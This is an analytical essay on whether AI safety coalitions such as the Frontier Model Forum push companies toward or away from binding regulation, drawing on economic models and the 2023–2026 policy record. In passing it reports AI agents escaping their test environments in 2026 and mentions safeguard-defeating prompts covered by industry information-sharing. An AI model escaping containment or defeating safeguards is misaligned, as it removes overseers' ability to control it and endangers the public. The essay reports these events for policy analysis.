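# Do AI Safety Coalitions Lead Companies to Lobby for Binding Rules?

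## What safety coalitions do and what counts as support for binding rules

An AI safety coalition is a body through which competing AI companies share safety tests, information about risks or draft standards. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Its members are mostly frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since the announcement, legislators in the United States and elsewhere have debated binding rules for these companies. Binding rules are legal duties that a public authority can enforce with penalties, unlike pledges or voluntary standards. Collaborating on safety might lead companies to advocate such rules, persuade legislators that the rules are unnecessary, or make little difference to companies' lobbying. No published study appears to have measured the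 effect directly for AI.

The Frontier Model Forum says on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying". It lists three tasks: identifying best practices, advancing safety science, and passing safety information between companies, governments and researchers. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. It has the tax status of a business league, which US law allows to lobby, so its policy of not lobbying is voluntary.

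The Forum's members lobby separately, and sometimes against each other. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety plan. Anthropic opposed it and supported a rival bill with a system for reporting incidents. Both companies had helped found the Forum nearly three years earlier.

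### Four kinds of body

The meaning of the no-lobbying statement depends on how lobbying is defined. Advocacy is any attempt to influence policy. Lobbying, defined narrowly, is advocacy that a company or group aims directly at officials on particular measures. By that definition, the Forum would not be lobbying if it published papers on how to test a model and officials then adopted the method. When the Forum launched, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it a trade organisation and quoted the Harvard lecturer Mark Fagan's broader view that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying.

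Companies fund trade associations to represent their interests to government, usually by lobbying. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one such association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it. The governor signed the bill.

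Multi-stakeholder bodies bring companies together with groups that have other interests, such as charities, unions, hospitals or academic researchers. One example in AI is the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology firms. A body with mixed membership can still take part in politics. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes the coalition alongside Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce.

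A self-regulatory organisation goes further than any of these because it sets rules for its members and enforces them, with or without a public supervisor. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Every brokerage firm must join, and FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can hear appeals (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). The AI example is so far only a plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The authority would borrow from FINRA but have no government oversight, and nobody has yet set out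 what enforcement powers it would have.

Thomas regards the Forum as an early form of self-regulatory organisation that lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and a government supervisor. That description is fair, because sharing test results is far from regulating anyone. The effect of a safety coalition on lobbying is also hard to isolate. In one year, the same company may sit in a coalition, pay several trade associations and help to design a self-regulator, and its lobbying reflects all of these as well as its own interests.

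### Four possible relations between collaboration and lobbying

**Collaboration leads members to seek law.** A company that tests its models for longer releases them later and may lose customers to a competitor outside the coalition that does not follow its standards. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee on new models. The company said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Members who have agreed on a standard therefore have a reason to want everyone bound by it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument on 30 November 2026, when he wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios column.

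Critics see a less public-spirited motive in the same behaviour. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas doubts that compliance costs would keep many rivals out, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing. Even if the critics are right, a company's motive matters more for what a binding rule contains than for whether lobbying for it counts as support.

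**Collaboration forestalls law.** Voluntary action by companies forestalls law when it makes a binding rule less likely. The obvious candidate is the accord that the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the text has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors. President Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Six days before the signing, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) drew on the record of finance to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow part but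 cannot replace public oversight.

Still, a voluntary scheme forestalls a law only if the law would have been more likely without it, and that is hard to show here. Trump had suggested two weeks before the accord that he would not sign new AI rules. The planned Standards Authority raises the same doubt. According to Stan, the laboratories first wanted a body with federal oversight and turned to a private one after a draft executive order failed to win support inside the administration. By that account, public oversight was already absent when they turned to a private body. The private body might still reduce the pressure on Congress, but nobody can observe that before it exists.

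Forestalling is easy to confuse with federal preemption, in which a US federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress preempts state laws by statute, and doing so can leave companies with more duties or fewer. In 2025 a House committee drafted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. A June 2026 draft would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build models, while requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo an independent audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its sponsors moved the safety duties into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and in November one of them proposed "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. So a company that supports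 preemption may be asking for a new federal duty, relief from state duties, or both, and an observer can tell which only by reading the bill.

**Collaboration shapes law that is coming anyway.** Here the coalition supplies the tests, definitions and procedures that legislators write into the statute, but doesn't affect whether they act. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a path in July 2026. Under his plan, described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first voluntarily submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the method had been shown to work, models would have to pass the assessment to be sold in the United States. The White House accord could lead to law in a similar way, since it commits the signatories to meet regularly on standards and accepts that codifying its steps may one day make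 sense. Shaping a law can weaken it as well as strengthen it. The original version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on catastrophic AI risks, required independent audits, but industry opposition got the requirement removed, according to a passage from the publication Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Illinois legislators put the requirement into a later bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed.

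**Collaboration may have no effect, and something else may explain the pattern.** One possible explanation is selection, where companies already inclined towards regulation are more likely to join. Members would then favour law more than outsiders do, even if membership had changed nobody's mind. Another is a common cause, such as an event that pushes companies both to work together and to call for law.

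The events of September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell what prompted companies to act. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had escaped their test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Senators were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint from Reuters. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and three days later OpenAI confirmed the work on a joint standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* dates the companies' talks to before Amodei's call, which suggests that the call did not start them. But some of the incidents happened as early as June,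 and alarm at them, or fear of legislation, could have prompted both the talks and the call.

More than one of these relations can hold at once. For example, a coalition might make its members more willing to accept a law but also weaken the law's content and delay its passage.

### A scale of support

To tell these possibilities apart, an observer needs some way of judging how far a company supports a binding rule. A workable scale has five steps, roughly in order of what each one costs the company:

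1. It calls for regulation in general terms.
2. It publishes a proposal that names duties and an authority to enforce them.
3. It endorses a named bill.
4. It spends money or staff time on getting the bill passed.
5. It accepts penalties for breaking the rule.

Most of the support that makes headlines is on the lowest step. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said in writing that frontier AI needs regulation. Some had gone a step further and published proposals, Hassabis in his plan and Amodei in an essay asking for a federal agency with power to block unsafe models.

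A company's support can also fall between these steps. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has drafted its own bill and says it has been pressing the underlying proposals on federal and state lawmakers since June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That is staff effort of the fourth kind. Anthropic declined to say how widely it had shown the draft. US lobbying disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on, but the company need not report which side it took or how much it spent on each bill.

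The scale measures how committed a company is to a bill, so the bill's terms need to be assessed separately. In April OpenAI appeared to be on the third step with SB 3444, but that bill had no means of enforcing its safety plans and offered a shield from liability. By May the company was telling the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield and had simply been silent about it. The federal draft of June 2026, by contrast, provided for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a developer backed such a clause while the bill still had a chance of passing, that would be about the best evidence available that it wanted to be bound.

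General calls for regulation are weak evidence of support for binding rules, because a company can make them and still oppose almost every actual rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited "regulatory interventions" when he testified to Congress in May 2023. Claims Journal (2025) reported that by May 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the firms arguing that state AI rules would hamper the technology. This need not be insincere, since a company can want one national law and dislike fifty state ones. But Altman's general call did not indicate which laws OpenAI would resist.

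A company that makes such a call also runs little risk of having to obey a law when none is likely to pass. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed nothing, and the president has all but promised to veto such legislation. General calls also cannot show that coalition membership matters, because non-members make much the same ones. Elon Musk's xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, yet Musk endorsed the September call for a slowdown along with Altman and Hassabis.

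### What a good test would need

A convincing test would compare members with non-members, before and after the members joined, on the same bills. A researcher who looked only at members would credit the coalition with any shift that affected the whole industry, such as the alarm of September 2026. One who looked only at the period after joining would credit the coalition with positions that members already held. Positions on different bills are also not comparable. For example, OpenAI looked like an opponent of accountability on one of the two Illinois bills and an ally of safety groups on the other, a month apart.

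Statisticians call the basic calculation a difference in differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer scores each company from 0 to 5 on the scale above. Members average 1 before joining and 3 afterwards, while non-members move from 1 to 2.5 over the same years. Members rose by 2 and non-members by 1.5, so the estimated effect of membership is 0.5. This estimate assumes that members would have changed as much as non-members if they had not joined, which is wrong if companies join because they are already becoming more supportive of regulation.

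Comparing companies inside and outside the Forum, or before and after they joined, is barely possible for frontier AI, which has only a dozen developers. xAI is the only major developer outside the Forum, so any gap between members and non-members could be due to Elon Musk rather than membership. The four founders joined in 2023, before most of the frontier safety bills existed, so there is almost no earlier lobbying on such bills to examine. Meta was not a founder and offers a slightly better case, but one company is weak evidence for a statistical claim. Trade associations further complicate the comparison, because a member can endorse a bill in its own name while an association it pays lobbies against it. Industries with hundreds of firms, such as chemicals, have enough companies to compare.

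## What economic theory predicts

Economists have modelled how voluntary restraint can prevent a law and how it can lead companies to seek one. Most of the formal models concern pollution. They apply to AI to the extent that safety practices cost companies money and citizens have to organise to get a law.

### How voluntary action forestalls a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a paper they published in its final form in 2000, model a contest between a few identical polluting companies and a much larger number of citizens, who buy the companies' product but dislike the pollution. It has three stages:

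1. The companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. The citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning has a fixed cost, because citizens must inform themselves and organise. If they go ahead, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the spending determines how much more the law makes companies cut.
3. The companies produce and sell, with costs that depend on the total cut, voluntary and compulsory.

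The companies choose their voluntary cut knowing how citizens will react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign would end in a law requiring a cut of 10 units. Citizens would have to pay for the campaign, so they would be just as happy with, say, 7 units at no cost to them. If the companies volunteer 7, the citizens don't campaign, and the companies save the cost of the other 3 units and of their own lobbying.

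Formally, the companies pick the smallest voluntary cut V at which U(V) = U(Z) − m − f. U is the citizens' benefit from a given cut, Z is the total cut the citizens would get if they campaigned after seeing V, m is what each citizen would spend on lobbying, and f is each citizen's share of the organising cost.

How much the companies volunteer depends on f, the cost to citizens of organising. If f is very high, citizens will never campaign and the companies do nothing. As f falls, the companies have to volunteer more to prevent a campaign. If f falls far enough, satisfying the citizens may cost the companies more than fighting them, and the companies may then volunteer nothing and risk legislation. An event that alerts the public to a danger can lower f, so it can either increase voluntary action or end it.

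Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory using data on releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992. They found lower releases per dollar of output in US states with more conservation-group members per resident. This supports the claim that the threat of a law leads companies to act voluntarily, but not the claim that voluntary action prevents the law.

The model implies that a safety coalition makes it easier for companies to forestall a campaign, even if the coalition never lobbies. When companies can't coordinate, each would rather let the others make the voluntary cuts, since all of them benefit if citizens don't campaign. They can still forestall a campaign, because a company will do its part if the campaign would otherwise go ahead, but only over a narrower range of organising costs. A body that lets competitors agree on a common standard widens that range.

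Forestalling a law need not harm the public in this model. Citizens choose not to campaign only if that leaves them at least as well off as campaigning would, and Maxwell and colleagues show that they end up better off than if companies had volunteered nothing and citizens had fought for a law. The proof assumes that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. The comparison is also with a weak law, because citizens are numerous and each is tempted to leave the campaigning to others, so the law they would have won is weaker than the socially best one.

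The model's assumption that voluntary action is permanent fits AI worst. In the model, companies can't reverse a voluntary cut, for example because it is built into their production technology. An AI company can withdraw a safety commitment by publishing a blog post, and Anthropic has already dropped one. If citizens expect companies to do this, they have less reason to stay out of politics, so it should be harder for companies to forestall regulation than the model implies.

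### How the threat of law sets the level of voluntary action

In the basic version, a campaign reliably produces some regulation, although real bills often fail. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, studied a regulator and a polluter who negotiate a voluntary agreement, knowing that a law may follow if the talks fail. They found that with a single company, some agreement always benefits both sides, and the company generally agrees to cut pollution more when a law is more likely. With several companies, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

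The size of a voluntary cut also depends on bargaining power. Suppose a law would require a cut of 10 units and has a 60% chance of passing, and every unit costs the company the same. The company expects to cut 6 units on average if talks fail, so it will volunteer up to 6. The regulator also expects 6, but passing the bill would take effort that she values at 1 unit, so she will accept as little as 5. Both would therefore accept any deal between 5 and 6, and the more bargaining power the regulator has, the closer the deal will be to 6. If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the range becomes 7 to 8.

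In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli treated the chance of a law as fixed. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator raise that chance by putting more effort into passing a law, which gives the company a reason to act before negotiations begin. Once the company has cut some pollution, a law would achieve less, so the regulator puts less effort into passing one. This weakens the threat of legislation, and the regulator gets a worse deal in the negotiation. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early self-regulation leaves society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, but better off when legislation is the regulator's only tool.

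A coalition that writes its own standards and then signs an accord with the government is following the sequence that theory predicts will be harmful. But that prediction assumes a regulator who wants the best outcome for society and would work for a law to achieve it, which poorly describes a president who has all but promised to veto one.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that the likelihood of a law can have a complicated effect on how much companies volunteer. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars hold a simpler view, that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a cut of x units costs the industry x² and is worth x to an environmental group. The group must pay k to get a bill introduced. The bill requires a cut of half a unit and passes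 with probability p.

If the industry has volunteered V, campaigning gains the group p(0.5 − V) on average, so it stays out when V is at least 0.5 − k/p. The industry then compares the cost of volunteering that much with the expected cost of doing nothing, which is p × 0.25. With k at 0.05, their formulas give:

| Chance that the bill passes | Voluntary cut needed | Cost of forestalling | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice |
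|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Forestall |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Forestall |

When a law is unlikely, a token effort is enough to discourage the group from pushing for it. When a law is nearly certain, the industry will have to make most of the cut anyway and can save a little by volunteering. In between, forestalling the law costs the industry more than it saves. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue might see an early burst of voluntary action, then a quiet period, then a second burst as a law becomes nearly certain. The Frontier Model Forum's early start is not evidence against forestalling, since the model predicts cheap early programmes.

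### Outsiders and the case for law

None of these models covers in much detail a company that stays out while its competitors join. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit unless the companies reach that level voluntarily. Under the tax, each company would emit 8 units and keep $64.

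If both companies join a voluntary programme, each emits 8 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it has to make the whole cut, so it emits 6 units and earns $84, while the outsider goes on emitting 10 and earns $100. If neither joins, the tax is imposed and each earns $64. A company does better to stay out if the other joins ($100 rather than $96) and to join if the other stays out ($84 rather than $64). So exactly one of them joins, which is enough to avert the tax.

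Free-riding therefore need not stop a voluntary programme from forestalling a law. But the same payoffs also support the opposite prediction, that a member may lobby for a law. If a law limited each company to 8 units, with no tax, both would earn $96. The member would gain $12 and the outsider would lose $4, so the member has a reason to lobby for the law and the outsider has a reason to resist it. The member would still oppose the tax, which would leave it with $64. Whether a company that bears the cost of a standard comes to support a law therefore depends on what the law requires.

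A company in the member's position wants others to bear a cost that it already bears. Economists have a less flattering explanation for the same lobbying, which they call raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company cuts prices to drive competitors out. According to *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak), the strategy is more credible than predatory pricing, works even if the rival stays in business, and can be profitable in the short run.

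Regulation can benefit a large company by raising its rivals' costs more than its own. Suppose a rule adds 1 to a large company's cost per unit and 4 to the costs of its small rivals. The rivals produce less, and the market price rises by 2. The large company earns 1 more on every unit, although its own costs have gone up. Rules with large fixed costs, such as the price of an audit or a licence, can have this effect because a large company spreads them over more sales. That was David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's proposals. However, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) showed in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that under certain conditions even the disadvantaged rivals can gain, since they too sell at the higher price.

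A company can use a rule to raise its rivals' costs even if it has not already spent money on safety and the rule makes no one safer. The company cares only that the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the company, after accounting for any change in price.

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how such a company can find respectable allies. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the bans because legal shops had to close. The Baptists argued for the bans in public, while the bootleggers supported them more quietly. In AI, critics cast safety charities and researchers as the Baptists and the large laboratories as the bootleggers.

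In Yandle's story, the Baptists are sincere. A rule is not bad just because somebody profits from it. But the Baptists and their bootlegger allies want different things from enforcement. The Baptists want people to drink less, while the bootleggers want the liquor shops closed but would rather the police did not search too hard for illegal alcohol.

A company that sincerely wanted safety would accept a rule that cost it more than it cost its competitors, if the rule prevented enough harm. In practice, sincerity and self-interest often favor the same rules. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A careless developer's mistake would then hurt careful developers too, giving them a selfish reason to want the careless one regulated. Similarly, insurers have sometimes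 lobbied for stricter rules on the activities they insure, because they pay when something goes wrong.

Companies can also profit from weak rules when they aren't trying to forestall regulation. de Bettignies and Robinson model companies that lobby for inefficient rules and then gain from behaving responsibly despite those rules. Such a company would participate eagerly in a safety coalition while consistently opposing strict legislation, and its safety work could be genuine.

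### A worked example

A small example shows when each prediction holds. Suppose a voluntary programme costs each member 4 and a binding law costs every company 6. The chance of a law is p without the programme, and the programme removes any threat of one. Under the programme, each member loses business worth d to outsiders who don't follow its standards. A law would replace the programme and bind outsiders too, reducing d to zero.

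Companies may decide together whether to set up a programme solely to avoid a law. Without the programme, each expects to pay 6p, where p is the probability that the law passes. With it, each pays 4 + d, where d is what the company loses to outsiders. If d is zero, the programme costs less when 4 is less than 6p, so p must exceed two thirds. A larger d raises that threshold.

Staying in the programme costs existing members 4 + d, while a law would cost them 6. They prefer the law when d exceeds 2, because it costs them 2 more than the programme does but removes the loss d.

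| Business lost to outsiders (d) | Chance of law needed for the programme to pay | Cost to a committed member without a law | Does a committed member prefer the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 67% | 4 | No |
| 1 | Above 83% | 5 | No |
| 2 | Never pays | 6 | Indifferent |
| 3 | Never pays | 7 | Yes, by 1 |

When d is 3, the programme costs 7, which is more than the law would cost even if it were certain to pass, so no company would join just to avert the law. If members lose enough business to outsiders to want a law, they lose too much for the programme to be worth joining just to avoid one. Members who lobby for a law must therefore have joined for another reason, such as concern about safety or reputation, or must have misjudged how much business they would lose.

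They may also have judged correctly at the time. Suppose companies join when d is 0.5 and p is 80%. The programme costs 4.5 against an expected 4.8, so forestalling the law is worthwhile. If an outsider then grows and d rises to 3, the same members want the law they joined to avoid. A coalition's effect on lobbying can therefore reverse over a few years even if its members' values do not change.

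Four assumptions do most of the work:

- **The programme removes the threat.** If it only halves the chance of a law, each member's expected cost with d at zero is 4 + p, and p must exceed 80% for the programme to pay.
- **The law reaches outsiders.** At d = 3, a member gains only 1 from the law. If small or foreign developers escape the law and continue to take more than 1 of its business, it is better off without the law.
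- **Members can't leave.** A company that drops its safety standards pays only 6p, which is always less than 6 unless the law is certain. On cost alone, leaving beats lobbying.
- **Lobbying is free.** Members in fact have to pay for it, and they may fail. At d = 3, raising the chance of a law by ten percentage points is worth just 0.1 to each member.

The third assumption matters most for AI, where membership is voluntary and commitments are easy to drop. Companies will respond to outsiders by seeking a law only if something keeps them from abandoning the standard instead, such as their founders' convictions, their staff or the embarrassment of backing out publicly. The fourth assumption affects how far up the scale of support a company will go, because a serious campaign for a bill may cost more than the law is worth to any one company, and each member would prefer that others pay.

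### Antitrust risk and shared knowledge

Competitors who agree to delay a release or limit how fast they train models may be restricting output, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent. Maxwell and colleagues believed that US law left companies free to agree on cutting pollution, but AI companies can be less sure that their agreements would be legal. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal limit on industry self-regulation and recommends carefully limited information sharing.

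The risk of an antitrust lawsuit adds to the programme's cost. Suppose it adds 1 for each member and d is 1.5. The programme then costs each member 6.5, so members prefer a law that costs 6. Without the legal risk, the programme would cost 5.5 and they would oppose the law. But a statute that merely permitted coordination would also reduce the cost to 5.5, without binding anyone. Antitrust risk therefore gives companies more reason to seek permission to coordinate than to seek binding rules. A bare exemption would also make it easier for companies to forestall a law by agreeing on standards, for the reason Maxwell and colleagues give. When judging a proposed antitrust exemption for AI companies, it matters whether it comes with obligations.

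Shared knowledge instead changes the cost of the rule. If members have already developed tests that a law can adopt, complying might cost 5 instead of 6. Committed members would then support the law once d passed 1, and forestalling with d at zero would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 80%. Both changes favour law. But if sharing also cuts the cost of the programme from 4 to 3, d must again exceed 2, and forestalling is worthwhile once p passes 60%. The effect therefore depends on whether collaboration cuts the cost of the rule by more than it cuts the cost of the voluntary programme.

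Collaboration could also strengthen or weaken legislators' incentives to pass a law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator works on a bill until the effort outweighs what the law would add to what companies already do. If a coalition produces tested methods and agreed definitions, the regulator has less work to do, which makes a law more likely. But a law would add less if companies already follow those methods. Collaboration should therefore help legislation most when it produces knowledge that companies are not yet using, or that companies outside the coalition refuse to use.

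### Observations that would separate the models

A company that joins a coalition to forestall regulation opposes bills, and if it can't stop one, it asks for a weaker version. It presents the coalition's work to legislators as a reason to wait. Maxwell and colleagues mention this worry about Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. The company's voluntary effort should also lapse once the threat of regulation has passed, at least where the effort is reversible. When the company joined is much weaker evidence of its motive, because Lyon and Maxwell find that even a faint threat can be enough to prompt voluntary action.

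A company that wants a rule to bind outsiders asks for a moderately strict one. In the worked example with d at 3, members would most like a law that copies their programme and costs 4, would accept one costing up to 7, and would resist one costing 8. Their support should grow as outsiders take more business and disappear if every competitor joins. But a careful member can also lose business to a laxer member and would then want a law to bind its own partners, so this motive can matter even though xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

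A company's support for strict rules is hard to interpret, because it may want safety or may hope to raise its rivals' costs. Its position on the clauses for small companies is better evidence of its motive. A company concerned with safety can accept an exemption for developers whose models pose little danger, while one trying to burden rivals has reason to oppose the exemption and to prefer fixed fees and licences to duties that scale with risk. A company's position on enforcement is also evidence, because one that wants safety has reason to support inspections and penalties that would apply to itself.

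Offering companies an antitrust exemption with no duties attached would also help show why they support a bill. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would take the exemption and lose interest in the rest of the bill, while one that wanted its competitors bound would keep lobbying. The amendments companies ask for are better evidence of their motives than endorsements, which reveal little because companies with different motives can endorse the same bill.

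## The record of AI developers' safety coalitions, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have shared safety work through the Frontier Model Forum since July 2023. In 2026 some of them also sought a public regulator, planned a private one when that effort stalled, and signed three sets of voluntary pledges. The order of these events is evidence on whether collaboration led the companies to seek binding rules, resulted from their already wanting such rules, or substituted for them.

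### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the Forum's *Membership* page lists those six companies. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also have publicly acknowledged that such models pose risks, published guidelines for managing them, and set up a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It has to support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and agree to help fund the Forum for at least three years.

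A company whose leaders think frontier AI is harmless can't meet these admission conditions. If members favour safety laws more than outsiders do, part of the difference will therefore come from the conditions.

The three-year commitment makes the Forum slightly harder to leave, and committed members have more reason to want a law that binds their competitors. But the commitment covers money and attendance, so a member can weaken its own safety policy and remain a member. Anthropic was a member when it dropped its safety guarantee.

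The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leader by several months and still qualify. The Forum chose a broad definition so that more companies could contribute. If a regulator used the same definition to decide which companies had to undergo testing, companies would have more reason to dispute it.

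In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another. The agreement covers flaws that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or manipulate models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one company finds a prompt that gets its model to help with a biological weapon, it can warn the others so they can test the prompt on their own models.

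This kind of collaboration gives members little reason to seek a law. In the worked example in the previous section, members wanted a law only once they were losing a good deal of business because of their standards. Warning a competitor about a flaw loses a member almost no business and delays no release. The Forum also focuses on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, so its methods would be little help to a legislator writing a bill on jobs, privacy or copyright.

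The rule against lobbying allows other kinds of advocacy. The Frontier Model Forum's website lists public comments among its publications. But because members' representatives sit on its board, the Forum is unlikely to ask for a binding duty that one of its members opposes. By 2026, members openly disagreed about whether they needed a common regulator.

The Partnership on AI is older and has a broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it also admits charities, universities and media organisations. It publishes guidance on subjects such as synthetic media and the release of large models. Its mixed membership makes it less suitable for sharing confidential information about vulnerabilities, but it exposes companies to people who want them regulated. The digital rights group Access Now, one such member, resigned in October 2020, saying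 that it had seen no sign of the Partnership changing its member companies' attitudes. This was one organisation's judgement, made well before the current debate over frontier AI.

### The search for a public regulator

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to new models for testing before release. President Trump extended the idea in early June 2026 with an executive order asking frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order also told agencies to develop a classified process for identifying which models the order covers and assessing them.

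The order was voluntary, but in the same month the administration imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress questioned the legal basis for the controls. Companies that had just seen officials take a competitor's models off the market had a selfish reason to want a regulator with known procedures.

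Two members of the Forum called for more formal oversight that month. Dario Amodei responded to the executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Google published a policy paper proposing a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Its governing body would include independent members and industry representatives. FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before frontier models were released.

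FARO would be only partly a public regulator. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that the regulated companies would supply much of its money and knowledge and help to govern it. Google also wanted it to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which Gondwe fears would make caution look like a threat to American competitiveness. Google asked for a new regulator only for the most advanced models, and argued that existing law, updated where necessary, could generally deal with chatbots and automated decisions.

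In July the administration appeared to be moving towards a similar design. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 2 July that officials were negotiating release standards with the companies. Demis Hassabis then published his plan for a standards body. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that by 20 July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry's input. Three days later *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA.

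Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably began working together no earlier than July, since The Straits Times reported that OpenAI traced the joint project to Hassabis's plan. They had begun by 12 September at the latest, since The Information reported private talks before Amodei's call for a slowdown.

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly objected. The fullest account is *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that summarises reporting by The Information. Stan said the draft stalled because it lacked support inside the administration, which the two executives' objections may help to explain.

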